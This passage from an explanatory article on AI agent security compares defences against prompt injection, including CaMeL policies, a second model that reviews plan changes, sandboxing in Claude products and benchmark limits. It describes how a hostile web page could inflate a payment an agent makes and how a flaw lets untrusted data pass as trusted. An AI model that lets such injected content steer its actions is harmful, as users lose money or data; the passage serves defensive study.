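The position paper *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, March 2026) argues that fixed plans and rules can't cover everything a general assistant has to do. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test can't say in advance which files the agent will need, because that depends on the error message. The agent has to be able to revise its plan to do the job, but an attacker may then be able to influence the revision.

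Fixed rules can also be too strict and too lenient at once. Xiang and colleagues discuss a CaMeL policy that lets an agent send money only if the user named the recipient. It would block a bill payment the user asked for if the recipient's details appear only on the invoice. But if the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page could inflate the amount, and the policy would still allow the payment because the user named the friend.

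Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions need a model, but that developers should tightly restrict what it sees and decides. For example, the model could review a structured description of a proposed change to the plan without reading the web page that prompted the change. Other decisions need a person. If a user asks for a summary of her "urgent" email, even a perfect model can't know what she considers urgent.

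Willison liked CaMeL partly because it didn't add another AI system to judge the first. His objection to that approach is that an attacker needs to find only one mistake. Xiang and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that human assistants make mistakes too, and that a realistic aim is to make attacks difficult while keeping the assistant useful.

Each position is reasonable for some actions. Maya might accept a small risk that her assistant sends a price list to the wrong person, but not a small risk that it empties the studio's bank account. Kairos lets its operator forbid some actions outright and leave the rest to the second model. However, that model reads untrusted text as evidence, which Xiang and colleagues advise against. Hempel and colleagues recognise that an attacker could use the text to influence its decisions.

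Xiang and colleagues also warn that benchmarks make these defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so a system with fixed plans could do much worse in real work. Most benchmarks also use attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

### What is in use

The proxy Anthropic built for Cowork failed where long-tested software held, which suggests a similar risk for CaMeL because it relies on a custom interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found a flaw in how the interpreter tracks data, so a value influenced by untrusted data can still be marked as trusted. Kairos uses established software for its virtual machine and network proxy, but the code that decides what to release is new.

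Isolation is already in everyday use. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code uses the operating system's sandbox, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools and any connected tool servers run outside it.

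CaMeL, its successors and Kairos are still research systems, and the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. A Cowork user in Maya's position can rely on isolation to protect the files she hasn't shared. For the contracts she has shared, she depends mainly on the model detecting the attack, or on being asked before the model sends them.
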